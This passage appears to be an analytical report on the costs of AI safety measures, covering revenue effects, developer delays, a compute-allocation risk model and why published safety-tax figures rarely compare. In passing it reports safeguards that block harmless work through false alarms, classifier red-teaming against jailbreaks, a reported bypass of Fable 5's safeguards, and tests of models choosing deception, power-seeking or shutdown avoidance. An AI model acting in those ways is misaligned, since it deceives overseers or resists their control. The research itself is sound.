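The revenue a company loses also depends on how the loss in quality is spread among customers. A company with half the market might add a safety measure that lowers quality by 0.2 on average. If every customer notices the same drop, the company's share falls to 45% and it loses 10% of its revenue. If the whole drop falls on 5% of customers, each of whom sees quality fall by 4, nearly all of those customers leave, but the company loses only 4.8% of its revenue. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 resemble the second case, since they rarely affect most users but block some subjects almost entirely. The revenue loss would be larger if the affected customers spent more than average, as security companies might.

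### What customers pay for capability

Leike claims that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because of its effect on price. A model that needs 10% more inference compute for the same quality is about 10% more expensive than its competitors. Customers who use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, can easily switch suppliers, so Leike expects the company to lose many of them in the long run.

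Some evidence on how customers respond to prices comes from a 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues, which found short-run price elasticities just above one for language-model tokens. The economist Li Gan cites it in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). At an elasticity of one, a 10% price rise reduces the tokens customers buy by about 10% and leaves revenue roughly unchanged. This looks much milder than Leike's prediction. But Gan notes that customers may respond more strongly over longer periods, which Leike had in mind, and a company with a close rival normally loses more customers from a price rise than the whole market does.

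Leike's other evidence is that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were less restricted than DALL·E 2, were more widely adopted. Leike acknowledges that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without paying a fee, which would have attracted users whatever the safeguards. The comparison also uses competitors' models as the baseline, whereas the revenue formula requires what DALL·E 2 would have sold without its safeguards.

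The prices of newer models give a rough idea of what companies can charge for capability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Fable 5 scored only 1.6 points higher than the older Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Customers who pay the higher price must value something that this test mostly misses, so multiplying a benchmark loss by a price per point would give a meaningless estimate of the tax. List prices also don't measure how many customers would leave if the model were slightly worse.

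Companies treat safeguard interruptions as something that affects sales. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in September 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic evidently expected this to attract customers. Neither company gave a monetary figure for the effect on sales.

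### What developers have disclosed

No developer appears to have published an estimate of the revenue it gave up by delaying or limiting a model for safety. Anthropic has come closest by describing its delays. It postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against model theft, and warned investors that safety measures could affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Gan adds, citing the company's filings, that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up.

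On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model, to strengthen security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. At $17.0 billion a quarter, Anthropic earns roughly $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion. The 10% is an invented figure, and the estimate depends mainly on it. The real cost would be lower if the company made up some of the time before release, or if customers bought later what they would have bought sooner.

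Another way to estimate the tax is to look at a listed company's share price. In principle, the price reflects investors' estimate of all future profits, including the losses they expect safety measures to avoid, so a fall after a safety announcement would measure the tax as the formula defines it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares instead jumped on the news of the delay, which, taken literally, implies a negative tax.

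The rise in the share price is poor evidence for one. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for an industry-wide slowdown and for mandatory testing by governments or licensed outsiders. Investors may therefore have expected rivals to slow down too, which in the choice model would remove most of the loss. The shares had also traded for less than two weeks, so there was little history to show how much they moved on an ordinary day.

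A different rough estimate uses Anthropic's compute accounts. Gan calculates from the company's filings that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 served paying customers. If the rest all went to research, and about 6% of research compute went to safety, as Anthropic estimates, then safety used about 4.4% of the total. Selling that capacity instead would have given paying customers about 16% more compute.

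The revenue forgone could then range from almost nothing to about 16%. Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so it might have sold the extra answers at the same price. If it had needed to cut prices to sell them, revenue would hardly have changed with an elasticity close to one. The estimate is also crude because the 6% comes from best-effort labels for a single week, and the compute not used for paying customers includes what free users and internal work use. A company without safety research would also probably have used much of the compute for capability research, which brings in revenue later.

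### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic's two most advanced models were unavailable for almost three weeks in June 2026, which might seem to offer a direct measurement of forgone revenue. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that complying meant switching both models off for every customer, while its other models stayed available. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

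Economists value events like this because the order came from outside, so the company did not choose the timing. A company that withdraws a product itself may do so when sales are already weak, and part of any later fall in revenue then reflects that weakness rather than the withdrawal.

The export-control order removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead of making them safer. Any lost revenue would therefore measure what the two models were worth to Anthropic compared with having neither, which is close to the no-deployment baseline. A safety measure that makes a model refuse 1% of harmless requests has a different and probably much smaller cost, which sales data from June could not show.

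Even the value of the two models would be hard to estimate. Anthropic had made them generally available only on 9 June, three days before the order, so there was no settled level of sales to compare with. Customers could switch to Opus, which kept some of their spending at Anthropic. There was also no comparison group, because no customers kept access. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreign nationals, it could have compared their spending with that of American customers. And Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported method of getting around its safeguards in more than 99% of cases, so sales before and after the withdrawal were of slightly different products.

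The available figures are forecasts. On 18 June, while the models were still unavailable, FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 would be $93 billion, the same as it had predicted before the order. The company's fastest-growing product, Claude Code, ran on models that the order did not cover. FutureSearch did lower the pessimistic end of its forecast for Anthropic's market value soon after listing, from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the order was lifted. In FutureSearch's view, the order increased the company's risk more than it reduced its expected sales.

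Later results can't settle the matter. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz offers several other explanations, including dissatisfaction with recent Opus models, Fable's data retention rules, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a seasonal dip. Anthropic told investors about possible "material revenue losses", but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) links those losses to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defence Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

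The episode is more informative about avoided losses. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because it believed someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. A safeguard that prevented such a bypass might have kept both models on sale, and the revenue from those weeks would then count in the formula as an avoided loss. But Anthropic had already built safeguards that many users complained were too broad, and it said other public models could find the same minor security flaws without any bypass. A developer estimating the losses a measure will avoid therefore has to predict how officials will react as well as how much harm the model could do.

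### Counting lost services instead of sales

Gan's model needs no sales data because it measures the services that customers lose. It follows a single AI company through a dangerous period, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, total computing power doubles every six months, and the company gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

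Two of the three uses affect the danger. Capability research moves the company forward at a pace that grows with the square root of the compute it receives. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard, or the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI:

hazard = (risk from time spent at a capability level + risk from advancing) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from then on. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year, which makes H 0.12 and the probability about 11%. Gan sets the probability at full speed to 75%, so H is 1.39.

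The value of customer services at any moment is the square root of model quality times the compute that customers use, so each additional unit of compute is worth less to them than the one before. This value is discounted at 3% a year. Gan then looks for the split of compute that makes catastrophe least likely, under two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months (about two months' worth), and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

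The simplest policy moves compute from customers to safety research and keeps the split constant. Services depend on the square root of the customers' share, so an 11.5% loss of services means multiplying that share by 0.885², which lowers it from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

Spending the same budget earlier works better. In the best policy Gan found that takes compute only from customers, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. This policy lowers the probability to 51%. Customers lose little early on because the company has less compute and weaker models, and the knowledge gained reduces the danger for the rest of the period. When Gan starts from a probability of 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

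Safety compute can also come from capability research, which delays better models but gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. Whether this is cheaper than taking compute from customers depends on whether customers can immediately use the compute that capability research no longer needs when the dangerous period ends. If they can, every month of delay is expensive and the compute should come from customers. If they can't, some should come from research as well. Slowing research also becomes the better option when research takes up a large enough share of compute, which Gan puts at about 64%. Since at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, slowing its capability research is the better option under Gan's model.

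These probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40%, which assumes that safety research works well. The results also depend heavily on how customers value services. With a constant split and the same 11.5% limit, the final probability is 45% if value grows with the fourth root of services and 65% if it grows in direct proportion. In one case where danger continues after the period ends, a policy that respects the limit leaves the probability at 99%.

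The model also has no prices, so it can't convert the 11.5% into revenue. A company that rations access might deprive customers of services without losing any sales. The model includes rivals only as the reason for the 12-month limit, although the choice model suggests that rivals largely determine the revenue lost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competing laboratories to the same framework.

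The percentage tax also depends on the period measured. The 11.5% of services lost during the 18 months equals only 0.37% of the services over five years, because compute and model quality grow so much. Another companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines a stricter policy that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to as little as 8%. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years, but all of it over two years.

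## Why published figures for different techniques rarely compare

Researchers have published cost figures for safety techniques at every stage, from the text a model learns from to the programs that check its conversations after release. These figures rarely measure the same thing, so a developer choosing between techniques usually can't use them to rank the options by cost. Two results from early 2026 illustrate the problem.

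### Teaching a model about well-behaved AI

Alignment pretraining changes the text a base model learns from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models pick up expectations about how AI systems behave from what people have written about AI, including science fiction and warnings about dangerous systems. To test this, they pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. One got an extra 1% of text in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned action. Other language models wrote this text as news articles, research papers and stories.

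Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios involving deception, power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and similar matters, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra text did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell by about as much, from 40% to 6%.

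One paper defines the safety tax as the complexity of implementing a technique and the loss of general capability. It describes the complexity in words, saying that the technique needs no new algorithm, no change to the model's design and no filtering. Every version received the same instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, and the paper reports a capability loss of 2–4 points across seven tests. The individual scores imply a loss of 4.6 points for the model trained on the extra text throughout, and about 2 points for versions trained on it only near the end.

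The 4.6-point loss was measured on the finished models, so it shouldn't be compared with the fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, which was measured on the base models. After the later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra text. The safety gain to compare with the tax is therefore 25 points, not 36.

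The baseline also had an advantage. The makers of the ordinary training text had tuned it heavily on four of the seven tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered those scores. The model with the extra text lost an average of 7 points on those four tests and 1 point on the other three. A developer who retuned the whole mixture might recover much of the loss. Chance may also explain some of the difference. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the researchers could not repeat any of them.

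### Checking the conversation

Classifiers, which Anthropic also uses on Fable 5, can check both requests and answers without changing the model itself. Anthropic trained its first set using a written list of what the model may and may not help with. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer requests. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

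Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the next version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity, screens every exchange using almost no extra compute. Only the exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a more capable classifier. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1% and refusals of harmless requests at 0.05%.

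The refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the compute figure is for Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier is a larger share of the cost of a cheaper model, so the overhead could be as high as 5% for a model that cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0.

### Eight published taxes

The table lists these two results alongside six from earlier studies. The last column shows what each published figure includes besides lost performance.

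| Technique and study | Baseline | Measure | Tax | Safety gained | Parameters | Costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples (DirectRefusal), Huang and colleagues | Reasoning model before safety training | Average of three mathematics and science tests | 30.9 points | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% | 32 billion | None |
| Null-space training, Niu and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct | Seven general tests | −1.0 to 2.9 points | Harmful answers on HarmBench 7.5% → 0.2% | 8 billion | None |
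| Adapter that switches on when needed (SafeRI), Ma and colleagues | Released Qwen model | Average of three image tests | 0.2 points | Safety score 86.6 → 88.9 | 9 billion | None |
| All of Qwen3's safety training, Yoon and colleagues | Copy with refusals edited out | Judge's preference on harmless English questions | 57.4%, where 50% means no tax | Unsafe answers 79% → 7% | 32 billion | None |
| Gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | Same design and compute, no masking | Prediction of general-knowledge text | 5% of training compute | 99% penalty on biology | 0.25 billion | None |
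| Alignment pretraining, Tice and colleagues | Same training without the extra text | Average of seven general tests | 4.6 points | Misaligned choices 34% → 9% | 6.9 billion | Development, in words only |
| Input-output classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues | Same model without classifiers | Serving compute and refusals | About 1% of compute and 0.05% of harmless requests | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attacks | Undisclosed | Running |
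| Safeguards on Fable 5.1, Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 points | No single figure | Undisclosed | None |

Comparisons within a study are usually sound. Ma and colleagues tested SafeRI and direct preference optimisation on the same model with the same tests, so the two results can be compared. Only three of the 28 possible pairs between studies come close to being comparable.

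The studies of alignment pretraining and null-space training used models of similar size, and both tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. Alignment pretraining lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and the GSM8K score by 5, while null-space training lowered MMLU by 0.15 and raised GSM8K by 1. These results are a rough guide to which technique does more damage to general ability, but they don't show which is more worth using, because the techniques address different problems. Null-space training makes a model refuse harmful requests from users, while alignment pretraining makes it less inclined to misbehave of its own accord, and a developer may well want both.

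Gradient masking and the classifiers both limit access to dangerous knowledge, and both taxes are measured in compute, so they can be compared if the reader assumes a split between training and serving. With 100 units for training and 400 for serving, the classifiers add 4 units. Making up a 5% penalty from gradient masking takes about 5 more units of training, and the slightly larger model that results needs about 10 more units for serving. The classifiers appear to add roughly a quarter as much compute. But this comparison applies a result from a 254-million-parameter model to a commercial one. The protection also differs, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the classifiers, whereas a masked model never stored most of the dangerous knowledge in the part that remains.

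The figure for the classifiers is in compute and refusals, while the figure for the safeguards on Fable 5.1 is in test points, so the two can't be compared directly. They ought to be the easiest pair to compare, because one company built both and each figure comes from a comparison with an identical model without the protection. Publishing both kinds of figure for both systems would have been enough to compare them.

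The remaining pairs of figures can't be compared, for several reasons at once. DirectRefusal's loss of 30.9 points is about 150 times SafeRI's 0.2, but the two techniques were applied to different models and measured on different tests. DirectRefusal repaired a model that answered most harmful requests, and its loss was measured on difficult mathematics and science. SafeRI made a small improvement to a model that was already fairly safe, and was tested on understanding images.

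### A ranking that reverses

Even when the published figures are accurate and in known units, two techniques can rank in opposite orders on score and compute. Suppose technique A lowers a model's score by 2 points and adds no compute, while technique B leaves the score unchanged but adds 20% to serving compute. To compare them, the developer has to know how much extra compute would regain A's 2 points.

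| Compute needed to regain 2 points | Share of traffic B runs on | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 20% | A |
| 40% | All | 40% | 20% | B |
| 10% | One twentieth | 10% | 1% | B |
| 40% | One twentieth | 40% | 1% | B |

A benchmark study might report that technique A lowers a model's score by 2 points, while a systems study reports that technique B adds 20% to compute on the traffic where it runs. If regaining the 2 points takes x% more compute and B runs on a share f of the traffic, A adds less compute than B only when x is less than 20f. Published figures normally include neither x nor f, so a reader could defend choosing either technique.

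Anthropic's classifiers went through a similar change. With 23.7% overhead, the first version would rank below A in the table's first row. The version that sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier has about 1% overhead and would rank well above A. So a ranking compiled in 2025 could have been correct then but wrong a year later.

Other safeguards have also come to reduce usefulness less, without any change to the model. In August, two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may be out of date as well. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes Anthropic's footnote attributing the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards"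 had intervened. It points out that the benchmark's subjects, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, have nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the whole gap came from false alarms.

The 5.1-point figure also doesn't account for customers who dislike the interruptions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

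### Different amounts and kinds of safety

Dividing each tax by its safety gain doesn't make the techniques comparable. DirectRefusal lost about half a point of capability for each point by which it reduced harmful answers, and alignment pretraining lost about a fifth of a point for each point by which it reduced misaligned choices. These rates don't show that alignment pretraining is more efficient, because harmful answers and misaligned choices are different things. Ma and colleagues also found that such a rate varies along a frontier.

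The classifier studies report serious weaknesses per thousand attacks, which is even harder to convert. Cunningham and colleagues found one in 198,000 attempts on their final system and two in 226,000 on an earlier design. With so few found, the underlying rates could easily be the same. The attackers also had different amounts of time and, in later rounds, different questions.

### Unequal testing

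The way a researcher tests a model can affect its score more than most safety measures do. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from the test's maker, ARC Prize, quoted by Mowshowitz. The difference of 29.7 points is larger than every tax the table gives in points, except DirectRefusal's. If a laboratory used the adapted set-up for an unsafe model and the standard one for an equally able safe model, it would measure a large tax that didn't exist, and if it swapped the set-ups, it would measure an equally large negative tax.

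A team that has spent months with its baseline knows which prompts and tools suit it, and can unintentionally favor it by running the new safe model the same way. Tice and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the settings and number of solved examples that worked best for their models as a group, then using them for every version.

The same set-up can suit one model better than another, so identical settings don't guarantee equal elicitation. Researchers can tune the set-up separately for each model, with the same time and budget, to measure what each can do, or use one standard set-up to measure what a customer who doesn't adjust anything will get. Both are reasonable measures of the tax, and reporting both shows how much of the gap depends on the set-up.

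Differences in scoring rules also make it hard to compare figures for safeguards that interrupt a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, when safeguards interrupted Fable 5, the model that took over could still earn the points. On OSWorld and AutomationBench, according to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. The same interruption reduces the score by more on some tests than on others, so averaging the tests would mix two definitions of the tax.

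### Small models standing in for large ones

The six models of known size in the table have between 254 million and 32 billion parameters. The two taxes listed for the most advanced models are for safeguards placed around the model, so the table has no figure for the tax of safety training on a frontier model.

Outside researchers can hardly avoid testing on smaller models, since they can't afford to repeat a frontier training run with and without a safety measure. But it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the tax on frontier models. In earlier experiments, the tax shrank as models got larger under one safety method and grew under another. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining has more influence on the behaviour of larger models, which might increase the safety gain from their technique, but they don't know how its effects scale.

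### Measures used together

Developers normally use several safety measures at once, and their taxes don't simply add up. If two measures each make a model fail 3 more questions in 100, the combined loss is 3 points if they affect the same questions and 6 if they affect different ones. Increases in compute can multiply. If one measure makes every answer 20% longer and another checks each word using 10% of the compute needed to write it, total compute rises by 32%, not 30%.

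Adding a safety measure can even reduce the total compute used. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' designs, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one on the same traffic, so together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Adding the two classifiers' taxes, each measured alone on all traffic, would give 133%.

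Safety gains from different techniques don't simply add together. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about badly behaved AI reduced misalignment in a base model, and that adding text about well-behaved AI reduced it much more. Doing both worked about as well as only adding the text about well-behaved AI.

One safeguard can also weaken another. The system card, as paddo quotes it, reports that Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models that take over when a classifier triggers answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one attack test, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from those requests rather than from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 wrote itself.

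This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the fallback model received the requests that looked most dangerous. The tests also included many attacks that the classifiers are supposed to catch. Still, a developer who measured the classifiers and the model's own training separately would have missed how the two interact.

### Authors who choose their own competition

Researchers who propose a way to reduce the alignment tax usually also choose which methods to compare it with and how carefully to tune them. If they spend a year on their own method and a week on the others, they may unintentionally make the others look worse.

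Two papers give some indirect evidence for this. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts only the small set of words most associated with refusing. It compares the method on four models with five rivals, including the null-space training of Niu and colleagues, who had compared their own method with several of the same rivals. Both papers tested W-DOOR, a refusal-training method, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives the points lost in each paper.

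| Test | Loss with W-DOOR in Niu and colleagues | Loss with W-DOOR in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended instructions | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 23.8 | 6.5 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 37.7 | −2.8 |

Niu and colleagues measured a very large tax on harder mathematics, while Li and colleagues measured a negative tax for the same method on the same model. Differences in how the two teams ran the test must explain part of the gap, because the unmodified model scored only 24.8 on MATH in Li and colleagues' study, and Niu and colleagues measured a loss larger than that.

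Li and colleagues confirmed that null-space training hardly affects general ability, with an average loss of 0.04 points on Qwen2.5. But they found almost no safety gain on three of the four models. On Llama 3, they measured a harmful-answer rate of 2.5% on HarmBench both before and after training, whereas Niu and colleagues had measured a fall from 7.5% to 0.2%. If Li and colleagues are right, the tax is low partly because the training changed very little.

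This doesn't establish that either team favoured its own method. They may have used different settings or judges, and Li and colleagues' starting models had little room to improve. Li and colleagues also reported that a rival method, BFPO, made Llama 3 safer than their own did (2.5% harmful answers against 3.5%). Two papers are too few to tell how common biased comparisons are. To find out, an independent team would have to rerun many methods with the same effort for each.

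The choice of baseline can also make a true figure sound better. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute in their abstract, but they compare the new system with their own intermediate design, which used about 50% more compute than the first-generation classifiers. The first generation added 23.7% to compute and the new system about 1%, so the reduction from the system already published was about 24-fold.

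### What a comparable report would contain

A study would be much easier to compare with others if it reported the six things below. Researchers have reported each of them, at least in part, but none of the eight studies in the first table reported all six.

| What to report | What it lets a reader do | An example |
|---|---|---|
| A named baseline, with its scores on every test | Subtract from a different baseline | Huang and colleagues, who scored the model both before and after reasoning training |
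| A matched pair where possible | Attribute the loss to the safety measure | Tice and colleagues |
| A swept frontier, meaning results at several strengths of the technique | Compare techniques at equal safety | Hu and colleagues, who blended two models in different proportions |
| Equal elicitation of both models | Rule out a gap caused by the test set-up | Tice and colleagues, who chose settings for the whole group |
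| Error bars from repeated training as well as repeated tests | Tell a small tax from chance | Ma and colleagues, who trained SafeRI three times |
| One-off and recurring costs, listed separately | Calculate the cost for a given amount of use | Ouyang and colleagues, for training compute |

Error bars would probably take the most compute. Three runs each of Tice and colleagues' safe model and its baseline would take about 120,000 chip-hours. Repeating only the later stages would take far less, because the version that saw the extra text only at the very end started from the same pretrained model as the baseline, and its additional stage used 1 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the full run. This would miss the variation that comes from pretraining, but it would give some idea of whether a 2-point loss is real.

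Separating one-off from recurring compute matters because the ranking of techniques can depend on how long a company uses them. Suppose that building technique B's classifier takes 10% of a year's serving compute, and that B then adds 1% a year. Technique A adds 10% a year, the compute needed to regain its 2 points. After one year, A has used 10% and B 11%. After two years, A has used 20% and B 12%. A single percentage for B would not show this change in ranking, whichever year the author chose.

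### One number for every decision

A sceptic could object that no reporting standard can produce a single number that works for everyone, because regulators, developers and customers need different baselines and different measures of value. A standard might even make matters worse if people began to rank techniques by an official figure that suited only one of these groups.

The objection is a good argument against publishing only a number, but a report that states its choices doesn't force them on readers. In the earlier invented example, a paper that reported only "a tax of 2 points" would cover only the points lost by making the helpful-only model harmless. If it gave the scores of the base, helpful-only and safe models (40, 72 and 70), readers could calculate the tax from whichever baseline they needed, and a developer who knew what else the same budget could have achieved could add that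 comparison. A swept frontier lets a regulator look up the tax at the level of safety the law requires, even if the researchers preferred another.

Converting between units requires more information, but readers can often supply it themselves. A company knows how much traffic its classifiers would examine and how much it spends on training compared with serving, and it can test how much compute its model needs to regain 2 points. With those figures, it can apply the rule for techniques A and B to its own case instead of using an average that would be wrong for it.

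Some published results can't be compared, however carefully researchers describe them. No formula converts a reduction in harmful answers into a reduction in misaligned choices, or a result from a 7-billion-parameter model into one for a frontier model. To compare two techniques tested in such different ways, researchers have to apply both to the same model and run the same safety tests on each.
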